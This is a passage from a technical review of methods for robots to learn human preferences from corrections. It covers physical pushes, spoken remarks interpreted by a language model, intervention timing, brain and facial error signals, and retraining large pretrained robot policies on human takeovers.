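Mehta and colleagues' neural network adds an adjustment to the ordinary update. In training, it minimises the difference between the two sides of the stability condition from the last section:

‖α × adjusted update‖² − 2α × (error · adjusted update)

This equals the squared distance between the change in the weights and the error the change should correct, minus a term the network can't affect. The best output is therefore the average error among the simulated people who would have pushed this way. If everyone who pushes the mug like this wants weights of (0.5, 0), the network should add (0.20, −0.10) to the update of (0.30, 0.10), which gives (0.50, 0).

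Mehta and colleagues don't let the adjustment be longer than the original update, because a network with too much influence could prevent people from teaching any objective that was not in its training. If the limit is too tight, though, the network makes little difference. They recommend a tighter limit when designers have no reliable idea of what people want or how they behave.

The simulated teachers in the robot-arm experiments chose the best action plus random noise of 25% of the largest possible action. Mehta and colleagues then tested the trained robot on people whose actions were noisier than this and consistently biased. The robot's regret increased but stayed below that of the other methods. In a driving simulation, where a robot car had to infer whether the driver behind it would change lanes, most of this advantage disappeared at the highest levels of noise and bias.

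In a 12-person study by Mehta and colleagues, participants had to teach a robot arm three or four features at once. The study tested two filtering rules, the one-feature rule and a rule from Bobu and colleagues that ignores pushes that don't match any of the robot's features. Under both rules, some people spent a long time correcting the robot and still had high regret, while others gave up after a few corrections. These results are consistent with Mehta and colleagues' argument that learning one weight at a time slows the robot down. However, two of the three tasks used objectives that the network had trained for, so the averaged results mostly reflect cases where the designers had guessed the objective correctly.

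### Using words to interpret a push

A person who pushes the mug down and says "keep it lower" has told the robot which change they meant. QuickLAP uses a language model to turn such remarks into numbers that it can combine with the push. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the prompts and settings in an earlier version of the paper. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without training it for the task.

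For each correction, the system calls the language model twice, each time giving it the person's remark, a description of each feature, and the amount the push changed each feature. The first call returns an attention mask, which gives each feature a 1 if the remark is about it and a 0 if not. The prompt includes a warning that a feature can be irrelevant even if it changed a lot, which is the case that the one-feature rule gets wrong. The second call returns a proposed shift for each weight and a confidence between 0 and 1 in each shift.

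QuickLAP then updates each weight separately:

new weight = old weight + (s × feature difference + shift) / (s/v + 1)

The number v is the variance of the prior, and it sets how freely the weight can move. It is about 1 when the mask is 1 and about one millionth when the mask is 0, so a feature that the person didn't mention hardly changes. The number s is the variance that the system assigns to the language model's proposal. Apart from a scaling constant, here set to 1, it depends only on the confidence m:

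s = (1 − m)² / (m + 0.001)²

This formula comes from multiplying the probabilities for the push, the proposed shift and the prior, then finding the weights that give the highest product. If nobody says anything, the system can use the ordinary update.

For "keep it lower", suppose the language model returns a mask of (1, 0) and proposes raising the table weight by 0.5 with a confidence of 0.8. Then s is about 0.06, and the table weight becomes

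(0.06 × 0.30 + 0.5) / (0.06 + 1) ≈ 0.49

The mask keeps the other weight at almost 0, so the result is (0.49, 0), very close to the person's true weights. With a confidence of only 0.2, the table weight would be 0.31, about what the push alone would give. If the person had just said "careful!", the mask might include both features with low confidence, and the weights would end up near (0.30, 0.10), which still includes the accidental change.

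#### Calibration

The example works because the proposed shift was right. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the language model is reasonably calibrated, meaning that its shifts are correct on average and its confidence reflects how uncertain they are. The formula depends heavily on this assumption. For a feature the person mentioned, the proposed shift counts for half of the change at a confidence of 0.5 and about 99% at 0.9. At a confidence of exactly 1, s is zero, and the formula adds the whole shift regardless of the push or the mask.

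If the language model had proposed a shift of 3 for the mug, again with a confidence of 0.8, the table weight would have become 2.84, almost six times too high. The robot might then take long detours to stay near the table. The push could do little to prevent this, because at that confidence it contributes only about 6% of the result. Abi Nader and colleagues leave measuring the effect of wrong confidence values to future work.

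#### Simulations and studies with people

They compared the full system with three simpler ones. One learned only from pushes. Another used the mask to choose which weights to update but took the size of the change from the push. The third used only the language model's proposal, though the model still received the feature changes that the push caused. To measure error, they scaled the learned and true weights to the same length, took the squared distance between them and divided by the number of features.

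| Setting | Error from pushes alone | Error with QuickLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving with a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Simulated robot arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.044 | 56% |
| Driving simulator with 15 people | 0.58 | 0.46 | 21% |

Abi Nader and colleagues summarise the benefit as a drop of over 70% in reward error. This is true for the cone and puddle, but not for the arm or the study with people. For the cone and puddle, the error was also 75% lower than with the mask alone.

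The driving simulations covered four roads and six remarks, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". On average, QuickLAP was more accurate after one correction than the push-only and masked systems were after four. But its results depended on the wording. For the cone and puddle, the reported spread across remarks was 0.109, which is larger than the average error.

In simulation, the improvement came mostly from the shifts the language model proposed. On the simulated arm, the mask alone barely reduced the error, from 0.102 to 0.100, while the language model's proposal alone reduced it to 0.043, about the same as the full system. On the busiest road, the two were again almost equal, at 0.202 and 0.206. The push was useful mainly as context for the language model, and performance fell when the researchers left that context out.

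Results with real people were different, at least when they were not experts. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a Franka arm with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves in three dimensions, while speaking into a microphone. The full system and the language-only version performed similarly, and both had lower error than learning from pushes.

In the larger study, 15 people used a steering wheel to correct a simulated car. The language-only version had an error of 0.57, about the same as learning from steering alone, and only combining the two did better. People often said things like "move to the right lane", which don't correspond to any of the car's features, and the system then relied more on the steering. It also handled someone saying "stay away" while steering towards an obstacle by mistake, and someone pronouncing "cone" as "coin".

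Participants preferred the full system overall. They rated its understanding at 3.83 on a seven-point scale, against 2.03 for steering alone, but did not find it significantly easier to use or to predict. The evidence that they found it more collaborative is weaker than the 2025 version reports. It gives a p-value of 0.048 for F(2, 28) = 2.714, but the correct value is about 0.08.

The participants were also not typical drivers, since Abi Nader and colleagues recruited them around a university campus and many had technical backgrounds. Pushes alone are a natural baseline, but the researchers did not compare QuickLAP with the one-feature rule or Mehta and colleagues' method, both of which also try to prevent accidental learning.

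Speech is also slower than a push. Recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds. Each attempt in the first study of the learning arm lasted 15 seconds, so an arm working at that pace could finish 20% to 40% of its task before the words took effect. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models and local transcription could cut the delay to less than a second.

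### When the person wants two changes

All of these methods can discard something the person meant. Suppose the user wants the mug both lower and nearer to them, so their true weights are (0.5, 0.5), but makes the same push as before. The table uses the same invented settings as the earlier examples.

| Method | Weights after one push | What the person has to do about the second change |
|---|---|---|
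| Update every weight | (0.30, 0.10) | Keep pushing in the same way |
| Update one weight | (0.30, 0) | Make a push that mainly brings the mug nearer |
| Kalman filter | (0.50, 0.17) | Push until the second weight is certain enough for a cautious planner |
| Network trained on people who want only a lower mug | (0.50, 0) | Find a push that the network doesn't cancel |
| QuickLAP with "keep it lower" | (0.49, 0) | Mention the second change |
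| QuickLAP with "lower and closer to me" | (0.49, 0.48) | Nothing, if the language model proposes 0.5 for both |

The Kalman filter keeps the evidence for the second change, so its main drawback is delay. A cautious planner will at first choose the path further from the person, which is the opposite of what they want. The drawback of Mehta and colleagues' method depends on the simulated people used in training. If half of those who push this way want both changes, the best update is (0.50, 0.25), a compromise that suits neither group exactly. Someone whose preference was missing from the training may have to push again and again, and has no way of knowing why the robot responds so weakly.

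The one-feature rule has the worst result after a single push. But when the height and the angle were both wrong in Losey and colleagues' study, people taught the robot more accurately with this rule than with one that updated every weight. They could fix one feature and then the other, and each push did less damage to what the robot had already learned. Fixing both features takes at least two pushes, so the rule may not work if the mug is about to reach the table.

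QuickLAP lets the person ask for both changes in one sentence, but leaving one out causes more trouble than it does with the one-feature rule. If someone says "keep it lower" while also pulling the mug towards them, the robot won't learn to come nearer, however often they repeat this, as long as the mask excludes that feature. They have to realise that the robot has treated the pull as accidental because they didn't mention it.

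## What the timing of an intervention and a person's reactions reveal

The methods so far all start when someone pushes the robot or speaks to it. But the moment that person chose to step in is also evidence. Suppose the arm carries the mug for six seconds, and the person watches for four seconds before pushing the arm down. The push suggests that the path had become unacceptable by then, and the four seconds without a push suggest that the earlier part was good enough. A robot that uses both can also learn from the parts of the task where nobody touched it.

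### Learning from silence

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, turned this idea into a method called Expert Intervention Learning. Their example is a self-driving rally car with an expert on hand, who takes over when the car starts to skid off the track and gives back control once it has recovered. The method learns a Q-value (expected total reward) for each action. The expert never states these values, but their behaviour sets limits on them. If B is the lowest value the expert will tolerate, the limits are roughly:

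- Q(car's action) ≥ B while the expert leaves the car alone
- Q(car's action) < B just before the expert takes over
- Q(expert's action) > Q(any other action) while the expert is driving

After each drive, the method adds the new limits to the old ones and adjusts the Q-values to fit them all as well as possible. The car then drives again, and the expert should have to step in less often.

An older method, DAgger, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the robot gets into. This is tiring, and experts who can't feel the car respond to their steering tend to answer late and then overcorrect. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over, but it learns only from the periods when the expert is in control. Spencer and colleagues' method also learns from the rest of the drive. It learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert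 control, or about one minute at the controls, and it needed fewer expert interactions than the methods they compared it with, both in simulation and on a real robot. The expert also had to watch the car for the rest of the drive, because the method treats every moment without an intervention as approval.

When a person doesn't intervene, the robot can infer only that its behavior is acceptable. Someone who would like the mug 10 cm above the table but can tolerate 30 cm may never push it, and each second without a push counts as more evidence for staying at 30 cm. Spencer and colleagues accept this limitation because learning the best action in every situation would require asking the expert in every situation. The limitation matters little for avoiding collisions, but a robot learning preferences could mistake what a person tolerates for what they want.

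### Modelling the decision to step in

People don't step in at exactly the same point every time. MILE (model-based intervention learning), a method by Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), therefore gives each intervention a probability. It also separates what the person wants from what they expect the robot to do. As Wang and Fitzgerald describe it, the central idea is

P(step in) = Φ((value of what the person would do − value they expect from the robot − c) / σ)

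Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The threshold c is how much better the person's own way has to be before they step in, and σ is the noise in their decision.

Suppose the person's way of carrying the mug is worth 1, c is 0.3 and σ is 0.2. If they expect the robot's path to be worth 0.8, they step in with probability 31%. If they expect 0.4, the probability rises to 93%. But if the path is really worth 0.4 and they expect 0.9 because they wrongly think the arm is about to dip, the probability is only 16%. Their inaction then reflects what they expect the robot to do and is weak evidence of whether they like the path.

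MILE uses the noisily rational model to describe how people intervene. The timing of an intervention trains both the model of what the person wants and the model of what they expect, while the correction itself trains only the model of what the person wants.

### What timing adds to the position of a push

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the timing of a person's corrections helps a robot work out where the person wants it to go. They used data from their earlier experiment, in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into colour-matched holes. Each person watched up to 64 attempts and could take hold of the gripper at any time. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for its successes. The robot actually followed prepared paths, some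 of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. The data cover 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

The researchers first trained a neural network to predict interventions from seven features of the arm's motion, including how directly it was heading for the hole and how steadily it moved. Across 200 random splits of the data, this network did better than one given only the path's efficiency, the measure a noisily rational model would use here. Leaving out the distance to the hole improved most of the predictions, which suggests that people paid more attention to how the arm moved than to how far it still had to go. A model based on reward alone therefore misses part of the decision to step in. Under the condition that Hong and colleagues identified, such an error in the model of the person also weakens the guarantee on the weights the robot learns.

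To infer the target, Wang and colleagues combined timing with the position of the person's grip and the direction in which they first moved it:

P(target) ∝ P(time of intervention | target)^0.8 × P(grip and direction | target)^0.2

The robot calculates this for every point on a grid with 1 cm spacing. If the arm is heading straight for the red hole, someone who wants the block there has little reason to intervene early, so an early intervention makes the red hole a less likely target. For the second factor, another network predicts where the person will let go, and the robot compares that point's distance from the target with the distance at which people usually let go.

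The researchers scored each method by its KL divergence, which measures how far the inferred probabilities are from the true ones and is zero for a perfect match. For interventions in the first 90% of the path, combining timing and position did better than using either alone. When they included the last tenth, the combination did worse than position alone. By then, the gripper is usually close to the hole already, so its position reveals the target. Late interventions were also common. The later study by Wang and Fitzgerald, which used only the first 90%, kept 876 corrections, about a quarter of the total.

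Timing didn't make the final estimate more precise either. Once a person had let go of the gripper, its position alone identified the target about as well as the combination did, or better. Wang and colleagues think this is because the task was simple. But their comparison also put timing at a disadvantage, because they chose the weight of 0.8 using data from the start of corrections and kept it for the end. Raising a bell curve to the power 0.2 makes it more than twice as wide, so the combination made an accurate position estimate less precise before adding the timing. A better weight might have removed the loss, though there was little left to gain. The more promising use of timing is to respond before the person has finished pushing, but the study didn't test this on a live robot.

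### Comparing the moments around a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald turned the 876 corrections into pairs in which the person presumably preferred one piece of behaviour to the other. They then trained a network to give each piece a value V, so that

P(person prefers a to b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / 0.1)

Some pairs compare the corrected path with the one the robot had planned, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. Others come from before the intervention. For these, the researchers tried assuming either that the value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person steps in, or that it rises to a peak and then falls, as it might if the arm headed for the right hole and then veered away. Nobody can observe the peak, so the method alternates between guessing where it was and retraining the network.

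The researchers tested how well each version inferred the target and how well it forecast the number of seconds until the person stepped in.

| Comparison used in training | Error in the target (KL divergence) | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path against planned path, at 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Successive moments before the intervention, value falling | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
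| Successive moments before the intervention, value rising then falling | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

When a weighted sum of features replaced the neural network, the error in the target was between 1.57 and 2.57. The behaviour before an intervention was therefore surprisingly informative, though the correction itself was more useful for finding the target.

Wang and Fitzgerald also combined the 30-point comparison with the falling-value one, keeping a separate network for each. The combined version did well on both tests and worked about as well for people whose data was not used in training. But it was not significantly better than the best single version on either test, so its advantage is that one system can do both jobs.

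It was significantly better than a baseline adapted from MILE, but that baseline may be weaker than MILE itself. The first term in the adapted formula is how much the person values the position the robot has already reached, so, all else being equal, the baseline predicts more interventions when the robot is somewhere the person likes.

The training also gave every version the correct targets, so the low errors don't show that a robot could find someone's goal from preference pairs alone. The forecasts used the true target too, and covered only attempts in which somebody stepped in. A robot at work would not know in advance what the target is or whether anyone will step in.

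### When silence does not mean approval

A robot that learns from silence assumes the person has seen what it is doing. Suppose a person who is watching steps in 90% of the time if they dislike the robot's path and 5% of the time if they like it. If the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the person dislikes the path, silence lowers that to about 10%. But if there is a 40% chance that the person isn't watching, silence lowers it only to about 32%. The robot will be even more overconfident if it treats every silent moment as separate evidence, because someone looking at their phone misses all of those moments.

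In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed how people behave around a robot that nobody has asked them to supervise. They put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people in 39 interactions. The robot made 43 errors, such as brewing without a coffee capsule, and people visibly reacted to 42 of them. But the reactions came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became visible, and the delays varied widely. An arm working at the pace of Bajcsy and colleagues' study could finish its task before such a reaction began. People waiting for coffee probably react more slowly than someone who is guiding an arm, but even a one-second delay would lead a robot that records ten moments per second to count ten bad moments as approved.

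People also used their phones in 38% of the interactions, not counting phone use during errors. In 46% of the 13 interactions with more than one error, people disengaged, for example by looking at their phones or walking away, while in 69% someone physically helped the robot. So silence can also mean that a person has given up, and a robot that interprets it as approval would become more confident in the behaviour that made them give up.

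People might also leave a robot alone out of misplaced trust, because it has performed well before. MILE can represent this through the value that the person expects from the robot. Yet in the block experiment, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to step in earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes made corrections it didn't need. This is possibly because people hold a better robot to a higher standard, so that c falls as the robot improves. A robot that assumes c is fixed might then take earlier interventions as a sign that it is getting worse. But the participants believed they were teaching the robot for a bonus, which gave them a reason to watch closely and step in, so the finding doesn't rule out misplaced trust among people without that incentive.

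### Brain responses to errors

Some reactions don't depend on a decision to step in. One is the error-related potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity when someone notices a mistake, including a robot's. In simple choice tasks, electrodes on the scalp record a dip about 80 milliseconds after the error and a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies and reports average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. The 54% figure comes from a test with only two people.

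Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a detector is useful, because a robot that rarely makes mistakes gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. BCI, Decoded (2026), in *When a brain interface should undo a command*, a newsletter article, gives a simple calculation. If a system automatically reverses every action that the detector flags, and a reversal turns a wrong action into a right one and vice versa, this reduces the number of wrong actions only when

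original error rate > f / (t + f)

Here t is the share of errors the detector catches and f is the share of correct actions it flags by mistake. The article applies this to a detector by Weger and colleagues, which used electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy. The detector caught about 75% of unwanted lane changes in a racing game and flagged about 5% of correct ones, so undoing flagged actions reduces errors only if the original error rate is above 6.25%. If 10% of actions are wrong, undoing the flagged ones lowers the error rate to 7%. If only 1% are wrong, it raises the rate to 5.2%.

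The requirement is stricter for electrodes on the scalp. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interaction* (2007) reports recognising 76.2% of errors and 81.8% of correct trials, which puts the break-even point at a robot error rate of about 19%. Even with a detector that was right 87.2% of the time in both cases, the robot would have to err in more than 12.8% of trials. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, researchers made the robot err in 20% to 35% of trials, but few people would keep a robot that made so many mistakes. A false alarm could also do more lasting damage if the robot learns from it.

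One option is to use the brain signal only when it is likely to help. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) measures how much the signal improves or worsens each prediction, since a signal that helps on average can still turn a correct decision into a wrong one. But the signal is weaker in some of the situations where a person's silence is unreliable. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one experiment in which mental arithmetic reduced people's responses to a robot's errors, and another in which boredom did.

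#### Whether the signal shows what was wrong

In September 2026, the South Korean university KAIST announced a system that uses brain signals to tell when an AI has misunderstood someone. *Neural Value Alignment*, the paper behind it, by first author Xin Xu, appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August. People wore scalp electrodes while watching an AI perform tasks. Their brain activity differed depending on whether the AI was pursuing the wrong goal or pursuing the right goal in an unexpected way, and the researchers trained a network to distinguish the two. In simulations, an AI that received both signals adapted faster to a change of goal than one that received only one of them or relied on behaviour alone.

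This is more than a simple error signal, but an earlier result suggests that such distinctions are not always possible. According to the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Lopes Dias and colleagues could detect errors in cursor control under both normal and jittery feedback but could not tell the two kinds of error apart. KAIST's announcement gives no accuracy figures, and KAIST has run its correction method only in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) similarly trained a robot on feedback simulated from recordings of 12 people.

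Even a perfect "wrong goal" signal would not identify the right goal. This is less of a problem when there are few options. In one game that Achanccaray and colleagues describe, people guessed from a robot's gaze which of three objects it had chosen. The system used error-related potentials to help the person and the robot adapt, and the share of correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 trials. Ruling out one of three objects leaves only two, but the mug's weights can take any value, so ruling out one combination leaves almost all the others.

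### Faces, gestures and remarks

Cameras can pick up reactions without electrodes, but many of these reactions are ambiguous. The table shows some of what Stiber, Khan and colleagues saw around the coffee robot.

| Behaviour | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
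| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

An interaction lasted over five minutes on average, which gave people more time to smile than a single error did, so these figures are not detection and false-alarm rates. Still, a smile is a poor sign that things are going well. A workshop report, *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, describes similar findings from hundreds of videos of robot errors, in which people often smiled and sometimes stopped moving. Grimaces and frozen postures are more specific to errors, but a robot that relied on either would miss most errors. Physical help is also specific to errors and fairly common, but it is already an intervention.

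Some participants also reacted to things the robot did on purpose, such as taking two cups so that the coffee wouldn't burn anyone's hand. A detector trained only on malfunctions would treat these reactions as false alarms, though they may reveal a preference.

Facial reactions have the same limitation as brain signals. The ordinary weight update needs the difference between the path the person wants and the path the robot planned, but when a person grimaces, the robot still has only the planned path. If the mug is too high, tilted and close to the person, the same grimace could be about any of these. A spoken explanation can resolve this. People in the coffee study volunteered extra information about 58% of errors, for example that the machine was making only hot water. Groups did so for 96% of errors but people on their own for only 15%, so someone alone with a robot will often react without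 explaining why.

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that checks with a person who seems to be reacting to an error. Software tracks the person's facial movements and flags a possible error if they look like a response to one for more than half of a four-second window. It also listens for remarks such as "you missed it". A reaction counts only if the arm has moved within the previous three seconds, which rules out some reactions to other things. The arm then pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says yes, the software becomes less sensitive to facial reactions for a while.

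The researchers compared this arm with one that waited for people to report errors, with 14 people using each. The arm that watched for reactions detected errors faster, and participants rated it a better teammate. Because it checks first, a false alarm leads only to a pause and a question. But the researchers had programmed its recovery behaviours in advance, so it did not have to work out what the person wanted instead.

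## Corrections to robots run by large pretrained models

Many newer robots lack the planner and short list of weights that the mug-carrying arm has. They run a pretrained robot policy, a large neural network that is trained on many tasks and maps camera images and instructions directly to robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The policy outputs a short run of movements, called a chunk of actions, then takes in new images and outputs the next chunk.

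Engineers train such a network mainly by imitation, adjusting its parameters until the actions in recorded demonstrations become probable, given the accompanying images and instructions. If the demonstrators carried mugs high, the robot will probably do so too, but no single parameter sets how much height matters. Because the goal is implicit in the network, a correction can change what the robot does without producing a stated objective that anyone could read and check.

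It is harder to tell a wrong goal from a badly executed plan when a robot runs on a pretrained policy. If a robot with explicit weights carries a mug over a laptop, an engineer can look up the weight on laptops. If a pretrained policy does the same, it may favor short routes or may have failed to detect the laptop, and the actions look the same either way.

### Choosing among behaviours the network already has

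Many of these networks generate actions by diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a usable motion. Different random numbers can lead to different motions, so one network may offer several ways to continue, such as putting a bowl in the sink or in the microwave. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, a team from MIT and the chipmaker NVIDIA, use a person's input to select among them without retraining the network. The person can click on a point in the camera image, sketch a path or push the arm. For a click or a sketch, their preferred method samples motions according to

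P(motion | input) ∝ P(motion under the network) × exp(−distance from the input)

Bajcsy and colleagues' robot also combines a prior with an exponential score, but it infers an objective, whereas this robot only picks a motion.

Suppose the network gives the microwave a probability of 0.7 and the sink 0.3, and never produces a motion that goes through the cabinet door. The person clicks on the sink, and the door is in the way. The exponential term is 0.1 for the microwave, 0.9 for the sink and 1 for a straight line through the door. Multiplying each probability by its exponential term gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0, so the robot heads for the sink with probability 79% and never hits the door. A simpler method, guided diffusion, behaves more as if it added the two numbers, which would give the path through the door a probability of one third. In a simulated maze where sketches could cross walls, 6%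 of the paths from guided diffusion hit a wall, compared with 1% for the multiplying method and 1% with no steering.

The researchers then trained a network on 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a toy microwave and 60 of putting it in a sink. A user watched a real robot arm begin one skill and tried to switch it to another.

| Input | Robot attempted the intended skill | Robot also completed it |
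|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 34% |
| Click, with the multiplying method | 71% | 55% |
| Push on the arm | 89% | 30% |

Pushing the arm was the most reliable way to change what the robot attempted, but about two thirds of the resulting attempts failed. The robot completed the intended skill slightly less often after a push than with no input. This is probably because a push leaves the arm in a position the demonstrations didn't cover, and the network has to continue from there. Bajcsy and colleagues' arm avoids this problem because it computes a new path instead of imitating one.

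MIT EECS's announcement, *Robotic helper making mistakes?*, includes the advice to "just nudge it in the right direction" and reports a success rate 21 percent higher than without human input. That figure is for clicks, not nudges, and the increase is 21 percentage points, from 34% to 55%. The kitchen test measured intent, since the user had a particular skill in mind, but Wang and colleagues leave a proper user study to future work.

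Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, give the person's input a strong influence at first and then withdraw it. A separate, smaller network turns a click, a drawn line or a rough direction into a draft of the robot's next actions. In the basic version, the pretrained policy begins its refinement from

starting point = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × random noise

The robot follows the draft exactly when γ is 0, and the draft has no effect when γ is 1. Because γ rises with each new chunk, the robot first goes where the person pointed and then returns to the behavior it learned in training.

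They tested this on three policies that had learned to put bread into a pot or either of two toasters. With π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, average progress through the task was 60% without steering and between 72% and 90% with it, depending on the target. People stepped in two or three times per run. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users got about as far as experienced users but had to step in more often.

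With all three policies, the robot followed the person's prompt after at least 97% of interventions. But this measure covers only the directions the person specified, so it is little help in detecting unintended changes. If someone pointed left and the robot also tilted the bread, the tilt would not count.

Some networks produce actions one symbol at a time, as a language model produces words, rather than by diffusion. For these, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes inserting the person's input as the first symbols and having the network produce the rest.

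### Retraining on takeovers

Steering doesn't change the network, so the robot may reach for the wrong bowl again the next day. To make a correction last, engineers have to train the network on it.

Methods for correcting these robots descend from DAgger (2011) and HG-DAgger (2019). Both address a weakness of imitation, where a small error takes the robot into a situation no demonstrator encountered and it makes larger errors there. When a person takes over, the robot gets examples of how to recover. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how later versions changed who starts the correction and what form it takes. Diff-DAgger has the robot request help when its predicted motion drifts from what it learned, and CR-DAgger records small adjustments to the robot's motion along with the forces involved.

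FlowCorrect is for near misses, such as a gripper that closes just beside a cup. The person holds a button on a virtual-reality controller and moves their hand, and the robot adds that movement to its own. When they let go, the added movement fades out. The original network stays fixed, while an add-on with about 10,000 parameters learns from the corrections. The original network refines random numbers into a motion, much as in diffusion, and the add-on learns how quickly each number has to change to arrive at the corrected motion:

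required rate of change = (corrected value − current value) / remaining refinement time

Suppose the number for the gripper's height is 10 cm halfway through, and the corrected height is 4 cm. With half the time left, the required rate is −12 cm per unit of time. If the original network would lower the gripper by only 1 cm, the add-on has to supply the other 5 cm. A second small network, the gate, uses the depth camera's view to check whether the situation resembles one that someone corrected. If it doesn't, the robot uses the original network alone.

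The researchers tested this on picking up a cube, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a part into an angle grinder. They chose four starting conditions per task in which the robot usually failed and recorded ten corrected runs for each. In those conditions, successes rose from 4 to 134 out of 160. Training took about half an hour, so a correction could help only in later attempts. The study measured whether the task succeeded. Task success is a reasonable measure for near misses, because a robot that fumbles the right cup already has the right goal, but it doesn't show whether a correction can convey a preference.

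Engineers also have to decide which parts of a corrected run the robot should imitate. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) points out that a repaired run still contains the mistakes that led to the repair, so training on all of it teaches the robot the mistakes as well as the repairs. The paper's system keeps only the repairs, which come from other software instead of a person. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, raise the same problem for runs that succeed after a person steps in.

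The person's steering can also be poor training data. When Zou and colleagues retrained on 20 randomly chosen successful steered runs, the robot's motion became more jittery. They therefore keep only runs that resemble expert demonstrations and don't take much longer than the demonstrations. With this filter, two to three rounds of retraining reduced interventions in a bread-inserting task from 2.60 to 0.47 per run, averaged over three policies, and success increased by an average of 21.3%. However, the filter could also remove runs in which someone wanted the task done in a way that no demonstrator had shown, and those runs carry the most information about a personal preference.

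### Learning which actions helped

Physical Intelligence combines corrections with the robot's own successes and failures. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call their method RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, an expert takes over during some attempts, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. This gives each stretch of actions an advantage:

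advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

Suppose the value function predicts 100 remaining steps and, ten steps later, predicts 80. The advantage is 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot fumbles and the second prediction is 105, the advantage is −15. RECAP labels actions "positive" when their advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and trains the policy with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the "positive" label.

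RECAP skips this calculation for an expert's corrections and labels all of them positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they write that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. If an expert takes over to lower the mug and accidentally tilts it, RECAP labels the tilt positive too.

A preference that affects neither success nor speed is hard to teach this way. If the robot carries the mug high, sets it down quickly and gets a success label, many of those actions will count as positive, and the robot will learn from them alongside the correction that lowered the mug. The person would have to change what counts as success. The researchers tried something like this with T-shirt folding, counting a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. They started from a position in which the robot often got this wrong.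 After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Success labels can therefore teach a specific requirement, but this took 1,200 attempts, whereas a robot that already has the right feature can start to adapt after one push.

Their box-assembly test did use corrections, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each of two rounds. The number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The final robot folded and labelled boxes within ten minutes in about 90% of attempts. Both kinds of attempt went into the same training, so the result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

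For the newer model, Ai and colleagues had annotators rate the quality of attempts from 1 to 5 and mark mistakes. With these labels, the network can learn from bad attempts without treating them as good ones, and an operator can ask for high quality and no mistakes. Without training for each task, the model matched versions specialised through reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), for example at making espresso. People can also verbally coach the model through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Engineers can then train a higher-level network to give the same instructions without the person.

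*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the robotics team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes a method that needs no value function. When an operator sees a failure coming, they pause the robot, return it to an earlier point and demonstrate a better continuation. This gives two motions from the same starting point, one that the operator rejected and one that they preferred. Bajcsy and colleagues' weight update rests on a similar comparison, but between features. Meituan's network learns to predict both motions, and the robot combines the predictions. In the usual form of this technique, the combination is

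action = rejected action + w × (preferred action − rejected action)

If the rejected action moves the gripper 1 cm right and the preferred one moves it 2 cm left, setting w to 1.5 moves it 3.5 cm left, further than the operator did. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of w can make a robot's behaviour aggressive. After training on 200 demonstrations and 450 corrected episodes, Meituan's robot plugged in an Ethernet cable in 21 of 30 trials. It did better than versions trained on the same episodes with HG-DAgger or RECAP.

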